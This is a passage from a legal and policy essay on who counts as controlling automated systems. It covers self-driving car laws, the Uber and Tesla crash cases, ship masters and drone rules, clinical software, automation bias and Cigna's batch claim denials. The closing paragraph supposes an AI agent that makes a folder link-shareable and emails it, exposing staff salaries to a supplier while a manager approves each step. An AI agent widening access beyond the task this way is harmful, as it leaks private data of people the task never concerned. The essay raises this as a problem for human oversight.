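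In Florida, the automated driving system itself is deemed to be the operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the vehicle, "unless the context otherwise requires". A 2017 Texas law instead made the owner of the system the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. In Georgia, an operator can be a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who caused the technology to engage.

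Florida's rule protects passengers from being accused of driving, but police cannot issue a speeding ticket to software. Under the Texas rule, there is always a person or company to hold to traffic law, although someone who lends a car to a friend might be its operator while sitting at home. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a car with nobody at the wheel break a traffic rule.

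Many states' drink-driving laws also punish people who are not driving. In Florida and Arizona it is an offence to be in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the accused must be in or on the vehicle and be capable of operating it, whether or not they are doing so. Legislators wanted the police to be able to arrest a drunk person before the car moved. The British definition of a user-in-charge also treats control as an ability, but a person who meets that definition is mostly protected from criminal liability, whereas a drunk person in actual physical control is guilty of an offence.

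### The test driver in Tempe

The best-known prosecution of a person in an automated car involved a prototype. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, was sitting behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the car was approaching at 45 mph. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the test driver to intervene. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and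 automatic braking. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The investigators wrote that the automated system "controlled" the car, Uber's development division "operated" it, and Vasquez was its "operator". They gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages.

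Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports the arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. The two sides also disagreed about whether she had been watching a television show or reading work messages.

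*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when the car had failed to alert them. It classifies the car as Level 3 on the SAE scale, meaning that the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. If Uber used the car that way, Vasquez was entitled to wait for a request to take over, which the car never made. But Uber had employed her to watch the road because the software was unfinished, which makes her more like a driver using an assistance system. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she was driving or how much of the failure was Uber's.

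The British immunity would not have protected the test driver, because it covers only authorised vehicles. A literal reading of the definition of "autonomously" would also have the odd result that her car began to travel autonomously when she became distracted and stopped monitoring it. Courts would presumably look instead at what the system's design requires of the person.

### Benavides v. Tesla

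The second case involves a system sold to the public. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

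The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) support both sides. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit on that road. He admitted that it was his job to stop at signs, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet without sounding a warning or braking. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed drivers to use it on county roads like this one. In three months the system had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, but he could restore it by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive.

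Tesla argued that the driver of a Level 2 car "is in control of the vehicle and responsible for what occurs", which an expert for the victims had accepted. Judge Beth Bloom held in June 2025 that McGee's responsibility for driving safely did not necessarily make him solely responsible for the crash. An injury can have several legal causes, and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had led drivers to rely on it too much. She also described criticism by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, of a mismatch between the system's "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did much of the driving but little to check that the driver was paying attention.

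In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) puts the compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which only Tesla has to pay. McGee was not a defendant, so the judgment doesn't oblige him to pay the remaining $86 million. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the verdict as a warning that juries may not accept a strategy of blaming the driver.

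Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee was the sole cause, since no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages Tesla itself owes, or about $128 million. The victims' experts had conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. But the victims pointed out that Cadillac already confined its comparable system to the roads it was designed for, so at least one of the missing safeguards was available at the time.

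Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. On 9 July, business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt non-standard features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The victims answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In early November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

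Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to watch the road, and both looked down. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with a crime but did not charge the company. A civil jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility and made the company pay for the rest. Much of the difference comes from the type of proceedings. A prosecutor has to choose whom to charge and prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. But the comparison also shows that a driver's control of a car does not by itself relieve the company that built it of liability.

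### Asleep in the driver's seat

Suppose a woman is alone in her own car on a motorway at night. She is sober and has switched on an approved system that drives by itself but may prompt her to take over. She falls asleep in the driver's seat. The car fails to detect a temporary sign and drives through roadworks at 110 km/h where the limit is 80.

Under the Vienna Convention, a car in which nobody is awake still counts as having a driver, provided that the automated driving system and its use comply with national rules.

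In Britain, a person who falls asleep remains the user-in-charge, and so immune from prosecution for speeding, only if she is still "in position to exercise control". She is not if the phrase refers to ability, because she can't control anything until she wakes up, but she is if it refers to where she is sitting. The second reading is more plausible. Section 49 deals with a user who "moves so as no longer to be in position to control the vehicle", which suggests a change of place. The first reading would also make her nap an offence, using a vehicle without human control, with a possible life sentence if the car killed someone. She could defend herself by proving that she didn't know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that nobody was in position to control the car, but Parliament is unlikely to have wanted people to be tried for falling asleep.

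The user-in-charge loses her immunity if the car asks her to take over and she sleeps through the time allowed. This may not happen, because the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires an approved system to detect that a driver has become unavailable, warn her and, if she doesn't respond, stop the car.

In Germany, she is the driver and has broken her duty to remain ready to perceive. She may still not be to blame for the speeding, because the law would have allowed her to read a newspaper, and someone reading one might have missed the sign too. A court would have to ask whether the roadworks were so obvious that an attentive person reading a newspaper would have looked up and taken over. If the car injured a worker, she would have to pay in any case, because she is also its keeper.

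| Law | Who is driver or operator | Sober and asleep while the car speeds | Drunk and asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, once in force | She is, but with immunity for how the car drives | Probably immune until the time for taking over runs out | Drink-driving |
| Germany | She is | Depends on what she should have noticed | Probably drink-driving |
| Florida | The automated system | Not her offence | Possibly in "actual physical control" |
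| California | She is, because of her seat | Treated as the operator | Uncertain, as the offence requires driving |

If the woman asleep in the car is drunk, the case is hardest in Florida. The law there treats the system as the operator, which suggests that she is only a passenger. But she is in the car and could operate it if she woke up, so she fits the jury instruction on actual physical control. A prosecutor could add that the system is not the operator where the context "otherwise requires", and that drink-driving is such a context. The Arizona Supreme Court's test, from *State v. Zaragoza* (2009), is whether the person's current or imminent control of the vehicle presented a real danger. A drunk person asleep in a self-driving car may be less dangerous than one who wakes up and reaches for the wheel.

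If the car had an authorised driverless feature instead, a British user could sleep through the journey without worrying about a request to take over, because a licensed operator would be overseeing it. She would be a passenger even though she was sitting behind the wheel. Whether she may sleep therefore depends on which feature is engaged.

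## Final authority: pilots, ship's masters and clinicians

Traffic law places most duties on whoever is driving. Shipping, aviation and medicine rely more on an office, meaning a post whose holder has authority and responsibility no matter who or what is carrying out the task. For example, when a merchant ship enters a difficult harbour, a local pilot usually comes aboard and directs its course and speed. The ship's master remains in command and must step in if the pilot is about to run the ship aground.

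### Licence, command and discipline

States established these offices largely by deciding who could hold them. In 1850 Britain made certificates of competency compulsory for the masters and mates of foreign-going merchant ships, and officials could suspend or cancel a certificate for misconduct. The US Supreme Court upheld the licensing of physicians in 1889, and Congress provided for licensing aircraft pilots in 1926. A licence shows that its holder has passed an examination, and the authorities can revoke it.

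Command adds the power to give orders. A ship's master also has legal protection from the employer. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a shipowner may not prevent the master from taking a decision that the master considers necessary to protect life or the marine environment.

The authorities can discipline a ship's master who was not steering. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska in March 1989, Captain Joseph Hazelwood was in his cabin and the third mate was in charge on the bridge. The US Coast Guard suspended Hazelwood's licence for nine months, partly because he had left the bridge.

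### The pilot in command

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for how an aircraft operates and gives the pilot "final authority" over it. The pilots' association AOPA compares this authority to that of ships' captains in the days of sail. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, though the regulator can demand a written report afterwards.

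The pilot in command is the person who has final authority and responsibility for the flight, holds the appropriate certificate and ratings, and was given the role before or during the flight. The definition doesn't mention handling the controls, so a captain can let the first officer or the autopilot fly and still be pilot in command. The aviation lawyer Reigel (2005) writes in *Pilot In Command* that after an accident, investigators look closely at what the pilot in command did.

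A person with final authority can still share authority with others. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) give the captain "full control and authority" over the crew in flight, but make the airline responsible for "operational control", which means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. On US domestic flights, the captain shares responsibility for planning and releasing the flight with a dispatcher on the ground, and either can keep the aircraft at the gate. In Smith's terms, both can check the flight, but only the captain can commandeer it once it is in the air.

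### Drones without a pilot in command

Most of the general flight rules don't apply to small commercial drones, because these drones have their own rules in Part 107 (eCFR). Since 2016, Part 107 has given a certified "remote pilot in command" the same final authority and direct responsibility. It also requires the pilot to have a minimum of actual power over the drone. The pilot must be able to direct it so that it complies with the rules, and may operate only one drone at a time unless the regulator grants a waiver.

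The remote pilot, or a network of observers, must also keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this seriously limits drone use in disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It would replace what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The new part would cover uses such as parcel delivery and farming, but not the transport of people.

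The proposal would also change who is responsible. A comparison by the software company AirData lists individual remote pilots as the users of Part 107 and organisations as the users of Part 108. Under the proposal, a company would hold a permit or certificate and appoint an operations supervisor, who is in charge of overall safety, and flight coordinators, who watch flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate, and no flight would have a pilot in command.

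This arrangement suits drones that largely fly themselves. The company chooses the aircraft, the routes and how many flights each coordinator watches, so it has more influence on safety than the coordinator does. But a pilot whose manager wants an unsafe flight can refuse by citing a personal legal duty and a certificate that the FAA could revoke, while a coordinator who has neither can cite only the company's own procedures.

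The proposal would also affect pilots of other aircraft, who could have to yield to a drone that has no pilot in command. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, it would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to Part 108 drones.

Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline. On 10 July, the FAA sent its final version to the White House office that reviews regulations. The text was not yet public when Harrison (2026) reported this in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, has said that what is already public is "very much what's coming" (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). The move from pilot to company will therefore probably survive, but the details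 could change.

### The master of an autonomous ship

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a non-binding code for cargo ships that operate autonomously or by remote control. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* invites governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* sets 2030 as the target for adopting a binding version, which would enter into force in 2032. Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force.

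The Code defines control as "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". The Code's "agent", which performs or supervises control actions, may be a human or a computer, so control in this sense doesn't determine who is responsible. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times", even when software is steering. The master must be human and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The navigation software should not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

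The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if crew or other people are. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, provided that only one is responsible at a time. A master who takes over should first have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation.

This leaves open how much of the work the master must do in person. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records an agreement that masters can delegate certain tasks but not their overriding responsibility and authority. Some participants worried about lost connections and about masters ashore changing with every shift, although ferries commonly change masters this way. The committee that adopted the Code decided that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegation for now.

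Critics doubt that the master's role can move ashore unchanged. Shipping Australia describes masters and officers as people who "felt the ship" and made decisions where the danger was. A master ashore depends on sensors and a data link, and is not in physical danger if the ship sinks. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that several of the Code's principles cannot be applied in practice. It argues that either the human element is no longer at the core of operations or the ship may not be autonomous in the Code's sense.

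### One master, three ships

Suppose a company puts one master, working in a control centre on land, in charge of three small container ships with nobody on board. Each ship has a remote operator who keeps watch and can steer it.

The Code does not expressly allow or forbid this arrangement. An IMO working group supported the idea in principle in 2023 but left the conditions for later. *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (Council of the EU, 2025), a draft paper that Germany circulated in March 2025, observed that nobody had yet discussed those conditions in detail. It proposed leaving the question to the "experience-building phase" after the Code's adoption. The rule that a ship may have only one master at a time does not prevent one master from commanding three ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a master,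 and the company could argue that three ships sharing a master meet this requirement.

The Code provides for control centres that handle several ships. Such a centre needs a staffing document for each ship and a joint plan for keeping watch, which every flag state concerned must approve. A state that has approved a centre for one ship may have to review its assumptions when the company adds a second. The European Maritime Safety Agency has published a proposed curriculum that includes a "navigator" who monitors a whole fleet and intervenes when a ship deviates (EMSA). But the navigator is an operator, and the proposal does not by itself make that person the master of every ship in the fleet.

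| Event | What the Code expects | Can one master provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| All three ships sail normally | Time and information to supervise and intervene | Probably, with a good operator for each ship |
| A fishing boat crosses one ship's path | Someone who can override the software immediately | Yes, through that ship's operator |
| Fire on one ship and steering failure on another | Operators, including the master, who can take control in an emergency | Not in person on both |
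| Technicians board the third ship at anchor | A master on board | Not while she commands the other two from land |

In the double emergency, the master could deal with the fire and leave the other ship to its operator. She would still be responsible for how the operator handled the steering failure, even if she had no time to look at it. She could instead hand over command of that ship, but there may not be enough time for a new master to understand the situation. A second master who had followed all three ships since the start of the watch could take over immediately, but the company would then be paying two masters and would lose much of the saving.

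The technicians' visit is easier to plan for than a rescue, since another master can travel with them. If one of the ships picked up the crew of a sinking yacht, there would be people on board, and a literal reading of the Code would require a master to join them on the open sea. The drafters presumably did not intend this, because the Code's chapter on rescue provides for survivors to communicate with the control centre.

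The master is in a stronger position than the supervisor of forty delivery robots. She has a professional qualification, operators who must follow her orders and the right to overrule her employer on safety. Her position is weaker in one respect, because the company has her divide her attention among three ships while she remains fully responsible for each.

### Clinicians and software they can check

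In the United States, a clinician's authority also helps to decide whether software needs a regulator's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Since 2016, a federal statute has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
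- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, not a patient, by providing recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the intention is not for the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

A program that suggests an antibiotic dose based on a patient's kidney function could be exempt if it shows the guideline and the data behind the suggestion. A program that finds tumours on scans could not be exempt, however well it explained its findings, because it analyses images.

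The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance still treats urgent decisions differently, because a clinician who must act at once may not have time to review the recommendation.

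The fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible, so an exempt program doesn't become a device because a doctor never opens the explanation. As in Smith's reading of the road traffic treaties, the requirement is only about ability, and here the doctor must be able to read the explanation.

In a negligence case, courts ask whether the doctor treated the patient as a reasonably competent professional in her field would have. If such a professional would have noticed that the suggested dose was ten times too high, the software's recommendation is no defence. A doctor who ignored a sound recommendation could also be negligent. The doctor's ability to review the software's recommendations independently can therefore exempt the developer from FDA review while making it harder for the doctor to excuse a mistake.

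This division of labour is reasonable when a recommendation is based on a guideline that any specialist knows. It is less convincing for a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the model's logic, data and validation results. With that information a doctor can judge whether the model is generally reliable for patients like hers, but she may be unable to tell why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

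### The insurer's doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

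The reviewer is what Baum and Laux call a gate, because a refusal cannot take effect without a reviewer. The law is mainly about refusals, so an insurer that automates approvals has a good argument that it complies. Treating refusals more strictly makes sense because a mistaken one can harm the patient's health, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

The FDA exemption reduces a developer's obligations because a clinician can check the software, whereas SB 1120 adds to an insurer's obligations by requiring it to employ a clinician who decides. SB 1120 also lists what the reviewer has to consider, which brings it closer than most human-in-the-loop laws to specifying what the person must do. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and journalists have reported that doctors at one large insurer signed refusals in seconds.

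A treating doctor normally meets the patient and follows the results of the treatment. The insurer's reviewing doctor does neither, and works for the company that saves money if coverage is refused. A medical licence guarantees some competence, but to use that competence freely, the reviewing doctor would need protection from the employer similar to that of a ship's master.

### When the title outlasts the power

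There are good practical reasons to name a single person. In an emergency, somebody has to decide before everyone agrees, and the crew can act faster if it already knows who that is. Regulators and victims know whom to question afterwards. A named person also has a reason to learn what the machine can do before accepting responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. This condition is easier to satisfy if the law already specifies who that person should be.

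One drawback of final authority is that subordinates may hesitate to correct the person who holds it. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, and the captain dismissed the question. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines have kept the office of captain but have since trained crews to challenge their captains and captains to listen, so one person can evidently have final authority while others have a duty to speak up.

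A deeper objection is that the law can still name someone as the final authority after they have lost the power to control the machine. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. The captain of that flight was the final authority over an aircraft that contained a system he had never heard of. The second crew knew about the software and switched off the electric trim it used, but at that speed they could not move the trim wheel by hand.

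A master ashore can lose control of the ship more completely, because the data link can fail. An autonomous ship should then enter a predefined safe state, such as holding its position, until someone restores the connection. The master remains responsible "at all times", even when she cannot reach the ship. While the link is down, she can reasonably be held responsible only for what she did earlier, such as approving the route and checking that the safe state would be safe there. A regulator that blamed her for failing to steer during that time would be using the master's role to assign blame for something she could not control.

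Moving responsibility to the company, as Part 108 would do, avoids blaming a person who could do nothing, and is a better fit where the company makes all the important choices. But it also removes the person who could refuse on professional grounds, a power that is useful even when that person has lost other powers. A master who can't handle two emergencies at once can still decline a third ship before it sails. She would have a good case for refusing, because the Code asks companies to maintain the master's overriding authority and SOLAS protects her decisions on safety. She would still need to be confident that her employer would not find another master willing to take all three.

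## What people can in fact control

Legal definitions of control and oversight assume that people can take over from a machine in time, stay alert for hours and disagree with the machine when it is wrong. Experiments and accidents suggest that people often can't do these things.

### Time to take over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph while the drivers watched it or read a newspaper, and it occasionally asked them to take over when they had no reason to hurry. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers between 60 and 800 metres. They took longer, and their times varied more, when they were reading.

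People respond faster in an emergency, but other simulator experiments found that drivers given less warning also drove worse after taking control. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designing for the average driver, which leaves slower drivers too little time. A seven-second deadline may suit an emergency, but on an ordinary motorway exit it could make people swerve or brake hard for no reason.

Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a car may begin to stop itself if the driver hasn't answered a request to take over within ten seconds. At least one of the 26 drivers in the study would have missed that deadline without being asleep or drunk. In Britain, the time allowed for a transition demand will also determine how many ordinary drivers lose their immunity. Regulators would need a larger study to set that time well, since nobody in this one was older than 52.

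### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software.

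The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check a target again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

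The F-18 was shot down under this new procedure. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

The officer had a veto, because nothing could have fired without his order, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would launch a missile. A test that requires a positive human action might count his order as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would be much harder to satisfy, because it requires someone to understand what the system will do.

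Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down a friendly aircraft on fewer than one sortie in 20,000. If real targets are rare enough, a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in many of the cases in which it fires. The roughly 60 Patriot batteries faced only nine real targets in 30 days. The general who asked the laboratory for help described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

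The crews also had little evidence beyond what the software told them, so the option to override it was of little use. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, and weak communication links could leave a battery "very much alone", in the Defense Science Board's words.

None of this shows that a person should have approved every shot. The batteries engaged all nine enemy missiles, eight of them with confirmed success. Hawley accepts, as Singapore argued in Geneva, that such engagements are too fast for a person to take part directly. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this removed the Patriot from combat, because there is often no time to ask, but luckily no more missiles came.

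Hawley criticizes how the Army managed the system. He had warned in 1992 that automatic mode would cause trouble, but the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. US policy already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and officials considered the requirement met if a person sat at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

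### Following advice, good and bad

Automation bias can affect people even when they have plenty of time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the physicians received advice that contained deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

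*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a more complicated pattern. Their experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how an applicant they had chosen performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay.

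One group chose without help. The second got advice from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality. The third got advice from "generic" software that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this software might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed advice from both kinds of software at the same rate, and not very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias.

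The advice still affected who was chosen. Without software, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the generic software they discriminated against women, and with the fair software the gender bias disappeared but a nationality bias remained. So they followed some discriminatory advice and overrode some fair advice in favour of the applicants they preferred. They had been warned about the software, which is close to what Article 14 of the AI Act requires of providers, but the warning did not prevent the discrimination against women.

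The stakes were a few euros and the professionals never met the applicants, so a real bank's staff might take more care, though they might also take less. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

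In a review that Wilson and colleagues summarise, Vaccaro and colleagues looked at more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses mainly in decision tasks. Combining them improved the results where people were better than the AI, but made them worse than the AI's own where the AI was better. A company that improves its software may therefore find its reviewers introducing errors where they used to correct them.

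Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested for this effect at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

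An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare workers who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

### Seconds per case

A reviewer who can spot errors still needs time to look for them. The large US health insurer Cigna kept a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported from internal documents that the doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and that one doctor had refused 121,000 of them.

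At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of work. At five minutes per file, Cigna would have needed about 75 full-time doctors. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

Before PXDX, Cigna had paid many of these bills without review, because a proper review could cost more than the test. Requiring a doctor's review had therefore protected patients partly by making refusals expensive. Crootof and colleagues describe this role as friction. Signing in batches removed the expense. Appeals did not make refusals expensive again, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient appealed over a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an outside doctor found that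 it had been necessary.

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge had to assume for most purposes that their allegations were true. The health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna read them as letting an algorithm decide as long as a director "pushes the button", but the judge held that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language. He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

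In the order, the court did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was correct. Three of the six patients lost their claims about the software because Cigna produced evidence that PXDX had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence that it had. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in such lawsuits often struggle to prove that an algorithm was involved. Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the complaint that PXDX is an "algorithm".

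More ordinary workloads also leave little time. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks.

| Time per case | Cases one person can review in eight hours | People needed for 400 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 1, for eight minutes |
| 72 seconds | 400 | 1 |
| 6 minutes | 80 | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 17 |

The reviewer could divide her time unevenly. If she skims 350 cases for 30 seconds each, she can spend six minutes on each of the other 50. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, or 20 a day. If she picks the 50 at random, she will examine two or three of the wrong ones properly. To do better, she has to recognise a suspicious case within 30 seconds, probably from a summary that the same software wrote.

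The careful clerk in Cologne had twenty minutes for each file, so he could finish 24 in a day, while the clerk who only confirmed refusals cleared 150. A bank that wanted every file reviewed carefully would need about six times as many clerks. This cost is a strong reason to expect token review wherever the law has no rules on workload.

### Approving an agent's steps

Case-by-case review requires work that comes in separate cases, such as claims or loan applications. A software agent, which carries out a task by itself in many steps, may never produce a single decision that a person can examine. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to send a supplier the new price list. The agent copies a folder, changes its settings so that anyone with the link can open it, and emails the link. She approves each step because each sounds reasonable, but the folder also contains the staff's salaries, which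 the supplier can now see.

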